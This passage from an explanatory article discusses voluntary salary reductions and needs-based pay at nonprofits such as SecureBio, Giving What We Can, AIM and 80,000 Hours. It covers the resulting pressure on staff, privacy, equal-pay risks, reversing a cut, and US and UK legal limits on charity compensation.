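Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics at the nonprofit SecureBio, asked it to cut his pay by $15,000 a year from January 2025. He and his wife had been donating half their income and thought they were spending some of their savings to do it, but in December 2024 he found that they were slightly richer than when he had left Google. He thought it over for a month before requesting the cut. He was asking other people to fund SecureBio's work, and liked the idea of contributing his own money.

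In August 2025 Kaufman increased his voluntary pay cut to $135,000 a year, because his salary had risen and his wife's employer had stopped supporting voluntary reductions. The cut was 75 per cent of his salary (Kaufman 2026, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*), which left him about $45,000 of $180,000. He ended the arrangement on 1 March 2026 because he wanted more choice about where the money went. In *Donations*, he puts the pay he had given up by then at $83,500.

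His other gifts show why he might want that choice. In October 2025 the couple gave $28,000 to two candidates for Congress, and in early 2026 they gave about $150,000 to three policy groups. A pay cut at SecureBio is more tax-efficient, but it can't support any of these candidates or groups.

Kaufman wrote on his blog, jefftk, that he didn't want pay cuts to become a norm. He thinks that letting people choose where their money goes is valuable, and that the best place for someone to work is often not the best place for them to donate. He was especially worried that social pressure would lead junior employees and people with little savings to make imprudent decisions. His own finances were much safer. He estimated in 2026 that he and his wife could pay off their house and still have about $1 million, and they also receive rent from tenants.

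Others have done the same with less publicity. A commenter on jefftk's post had taken reduced pay for several years while living partly off savings, and was puzzled that more people didn't. The commenter suspected that people overestimate the drawbacks because a pay cut brings none of the satisfaction or recognition of donating.

### Why an employer might refuse pay cuts

Kaufman didn't say why his wife's employer stopped supporting salary reductions. One plausible reason is that they can distort decisions about whom to dismiss, as a commenter on *Consider earning less* pointed out. Suppose a nonprofit has to save $150,000 and employs two engineers, one who earns $150,000 and one who has cut their pay from $150,000 to $75,000. Dismissing the first would save enough, but dismissing the second would save only half the money. The nonprofit may therefore keep the second engineer even if the first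 does better work.

An employer may also want to protect people who don't take part. If three members of a team of five have cut their pay, the other two may feel they should too. Kaufman warned in 2022 that funders could make this worse if they began to treat waived pay as a sign of how much staff believe in an organisation, because managers would then have a reason to encourage staff to waive pay.

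Pressure to accept less pay can start before anyone is hired. In October 2025, an experienced applicant asked in *Would I be doing something wrong significantly undercutting other potential hires?* whether it would be wrong to offer to do a job that paid about $100,000 for less than $15,000. For a full-time job in the United States, accepting this offer would be illegal, because the federal minimum wage comes to $15,080 a year. A legal offer of $50,000 would still put pressure on other finalists and favour applicants with savings. Employers can avoid this by ignoring such offers until they have chosen someone, and then paying the advertised salary unless the new employee asks again for less.

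Giving What We Can allows staff to reduce their salaries but never suggests it. Luke Freeman, who worked there, said in 2023 that he and a few colleagues had taken pay cuts, and that the employees had always raised the idea themselves. This practice reduces the pressure on staff to take a cut, although a junior employee who knows that their manager took one may still feel some. It would be safer if only the person who runs the payroll knew about the cuts.

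Needs-based pay can create similar pressure. AIM's executives share their salary requests as examples, which should help staff who don't know what is normal. But if an executive asks for £45,000, a new employee with large debts may hesitate to ask for £70,000. AIM wants staff to ask for what they need and also to show restraint with donors' money, and some people will give more weight to the restraint.

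### Privacy and equal pay

80,000 Hours, the career advice charity, reports its staff's pay cuts as a single entry among its donors. *Our donors* lists "staff members, via salary sacrifice" in the bracket for total gifts of £400,000 to £1 million, alongside some of the charity's large individual donors, with contributions every year from 2017 to 2025. That total is 1 to 2 per cent of the about £45 million that the charity had received by January 2026.

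Reporting a group total gives staff credit without showing who took part or how much each person gave up. This works less well in a small organisation, because if only two people have cut their pay, each can work out the other's cut from the total. The US tax return can also reveal a pay cut, because it names the best-paid staff and gives their pay. If it lists a director at $60,000 and the organisation publishes a much higher pay scale, the director has obviously taken less.

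Needs-based pay can reduce employees' privacy, because they may have to mention an illness or a debt to get a higher salary. Animal Charity Evaluators found that some charities considered this approach hard to combine with open salaries, since pay differences reveal employees' personal circumstances. At one charity, some junior staff earned more than senior staff because they had student debt.

Colleagues may find these pay differences unfair, or fairer than equal pay. A single person on £45,000 and a parent on £80,000 might have the same standard of living, but the parent chose to have children, and the single person may be saving to have some later. AIM's staff overwhelmingly accept the differences, but the policy would probably be unwise at an organisation whose staff don't.

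Even people who agree with the principle may ask for different amounts in the same circumstances. Animal Charity Evaluators warned that some groups may systematically expect and ask for less. If women with two children asked AIM for £60,000 and men with two children asked for £70,000, AIM would pay men more without intending to. British and American law allow employers to pay men and women differently for equal work only if the reason has nothing to do with sex. An employer could look for such patterns in the requests, but AIM would find the patterns hard to interpret because it never sees the budgets behind the requests.

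Lightcone's method has a similar weakness. If industry pays a woman less than a man with the same skills, 70 per cent of her industry salary will also be less than 70 per cent of his. A peer benchmark with a fixed salary for each role avoids this most easily.

### When someone wants the money back

A salary reduction is voluntary only if the employee can end it. Giving What We Can budgets for everyone's full salary, both for this reason and so that it could afford to replace them. When it calculates its cost-effectiveness, it ideally counts the full salary as a cost and the waived part as a donation, so that its work doesn't look artificially cheap.

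An employer that spends the savings from a voluntary pay cut on permanent costs will have trouble when the employee wants full pay again. Kaufman's cut was worth $135,000 a year. If a nonprofit used that money to hire a junior researcher and the employee who took the cut then changed their mind, it would have to find another $135,000 or dismiss someone. Temporary spending, such as a short contract or extra computing power, would be safer.

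Employees can also reduce the problem by setting an end date for the cut, so that their full salary returns without an awkward conversation and continuing the cut requires a new decision. One person who read *Consider earning less* in July 2023 cut his pay only until the end of that year. Another commenter on the post advised against a cut for anyone with even a small chance of resenting it later.

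The employer and employee should put the terms of a salary reduction in writing. CIPP (2025), the British institute for payroll staff, notes that swapping salary for benefits requires a formal change to the contract and can reduce statutory payments that depend on average earnings. An ordinary pay cut can also reduce these payments. In Britain, statutory maternity pay is 90 per cent of average earnings for the first six weeks, so someone who had cut their salary from £60,000 to £40,000 would lose about £2,100 over that period. The employer could agree in advance to make up the difference.

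### Legal limits on nonprofit pay

American charities can legally pay high salaries as long as the pay is reasonable. Under section 4958 of the US tax code, reasonable pay is what similar organisations, including for-profit companies, would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. A safety nonprofit can therefore use AI lab salaries to justify its own if the jobs are similar.

The penalties apply to people with substantial influence over a charity, such as its chief executive. If a chief executive received $500,000 when reasonable pay would be $350,000, they would owe a tax of 25 per cent of the excess, or $37,500, and would have to return the $150,000 with interest. If they didn't return it in time, they would owe a further $300,000. Board members who knowingly approved the salary could owe up to $15,000 between them.

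A board can protect itself by having members without a personal interest approve the pay in advance, using data about comparable jobs, and record their reasons. The tax authority then has to show that the salary was unreasonable. GiveWell's comparison of its chief executive's pay with that of similar organisations is the kind of evidence a board needs. Even when pay is reasonable, a charity owes a separate tax of 21 per cent on anything above $1 million that it pays an employee in a year, so a nonprofit that paid a researcher $1.5 million would owe $105,000.

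England and Wales have no fixed limit on charity pay either. Trustees must spend a charity's money only on its purposes, and any benefit to staff should be a by-product of that. They usually can't pay themselves or employ a fellow trustee without specific authority. A founder who wants both a salary and a board seat at an AI safety charity there therefore needs to check that this authority exists before taking any pay.

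Needs-based pay is the hardest to reconcile with these rules, because pay is legally assessed by the value of the work rather than the worker's needs. Paying £90,000 to an experienced researcher with three children is unlikely to cause a problem, since companies would often pay more, but paying the same to an office assistant with three children might, if the usual salary for the job is £35,000. A commenter on Giving What We Can's formula argued that charities should never pay more than a company would for the same work, because the employee then becomes one of the charity's beneficiaries. Giving What We Can replied that nearly all its staff could earn more elsewhere. It would be sensible for an organisation that pays by need to cap each salary at the market rate for the job, even though this would leave some low-paid staff with less than they need.
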